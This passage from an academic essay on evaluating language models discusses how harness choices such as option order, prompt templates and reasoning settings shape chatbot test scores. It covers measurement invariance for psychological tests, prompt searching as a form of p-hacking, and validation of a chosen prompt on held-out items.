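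Another approach treats the model and its harness as one system, so variation between harnesses is itself the finding. Sugawara and Tsugita define understanding only under a stated condition, which includes the task and the format of the input and output. Cummins similarly holds that success with one configuration doesn't readily generalise to others. This approach fits many practical decisions. A school that buys a tutoring program gets a model with a particular prompt and settings, so it doesn't need a verdict on the model alone. In the extraversion case, the finding would be that the chatbot's self-description depends on the order of the options, which is useful to know.

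A score can change for reasons other than the system's behavior. If the script had failed to convert the ratings, the chatbot would have answered consistently and the difference would have been a scoring error. Calling it a finding about the system would conceal a bug. The approach also doesn't explain why one model handles all ten versions of a question when another handles only eight. To explain that, researchers again need claims about what the models can do.

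Sühr and colleagues would replace human tests with tests designed for AI systems. They compare giving a personality test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm: it may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot was dead. A psychological test has meaning, they argue, because its designers calibrated it on a particular population. To transfer it to another group $g$, researchers need *measurement invariance*,

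$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $X$ is the set of answers, $\xi$ the underlying trait and $F$ the distribution of answers. In words, members of the group must answer the items in the same way as anyone else with the same level of the trait. If models don't, then either the test is flawed for them or the trait works differently in them, if they have it at all.

This is the best of the three approaches for the extraversion case, where the eight items had no settled meaning for the chatbot. It is less persuasive for false beliefs, since the stories have right answers whoever reads them, and Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative. The replacement tests don't exist yet, and Sühr and colleagues name four open problems that researchers must solve before they can design them in a principled way. Those tests will still need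 a template, an option order and a scoring rule, so the instability that Tosato and colleagues found in adapted questionnaires may remain.

### Endless rescues, neutral harnesses and prompt searches

A defender of the claim that a chatbot has a capacity can always blame the harness for a failed test without contradicting herself. But each time she blames an assumption and then finds it sound, the harness becomes more trustworthy and, as in the earlier Bayesian example, the original failure becomes stronger evidence against her claim, even if no single check is final. A researcher can also decide in advance how many repairs she will test, and then report that the chatbot has not shown the capacity under the conditions she tried. That is weaker than saying it lacks the capacity, but other researchers can build on it.

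No harness is neutral, even if every model gets the same one. When Xu and Chen switched reasoning off and raised the token limit, the model Intern-S1-mini gained 40 points on a difficult multiple-choice exam and lost 29 on mathematics problems, so using either setting for both tests would have handicapped it on one. But a harness can be good enough for its purpose without being neutral, as Dethier argued about auxiliary assumptions in general. In the extraversion case, nobody has to decide which option order is neutral, because a stable trait should produce about the same score in both orders.

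The most serious objection is that trying prompts until one works resembles *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025), which concerns language models as research tools, introduces the name *PARKing* for adjusting prompts until they produce a result the researcher already had in mind. Suppose a model only guesses on 20 two-option stories and the pass mark is 15. It passes with any one prompt about 2 per cent of the time. If the researcher tries 30 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

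$$1 - (1 - 0.0207)^{30} \approx 0.47$$

If a researcher tries 30 prompts and reports only the one that gave a one-in-fifty result, her readers will think she has seen a rare event, when the chance of getting at least one such result by luck in 30 tries was nearly half. The economist John Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make the problem worse, because nothing discourages a researcher from trying another 29 prompts.

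The remedy is to search for a prompt on one set of items and test the winner once on another. A prompt that won by luck has only a 2 per cent chance of passing again on 20 fresh stories. If the winning prompt passes, the 29 others the researcher tried don't matter, because the fresh stories played no part in the choice. The fresh stories must also not be solvable by a shortcut, so she should include the ones in which Anna sees the keys move.

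Cummins tried the same remedy on silicon samples, choosing the best configuration on half of the human data and testing it on the other half. With 85 people, the chosen configuration matched the human correlation almost exactly in the first half but missed it by 0.38 in the second. With 500 people, its agreement with the human data fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The held-out set therefore has to be large enough for a failure on it to be informative.

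In the extraversion case, the researcher can't use this remedy to choose among her 24 harnesses, because nobody has a second set of items that shows how extraverted the chatbot really is. She can only report all 24 scores or look for extraversion in the chatbot's behavior.
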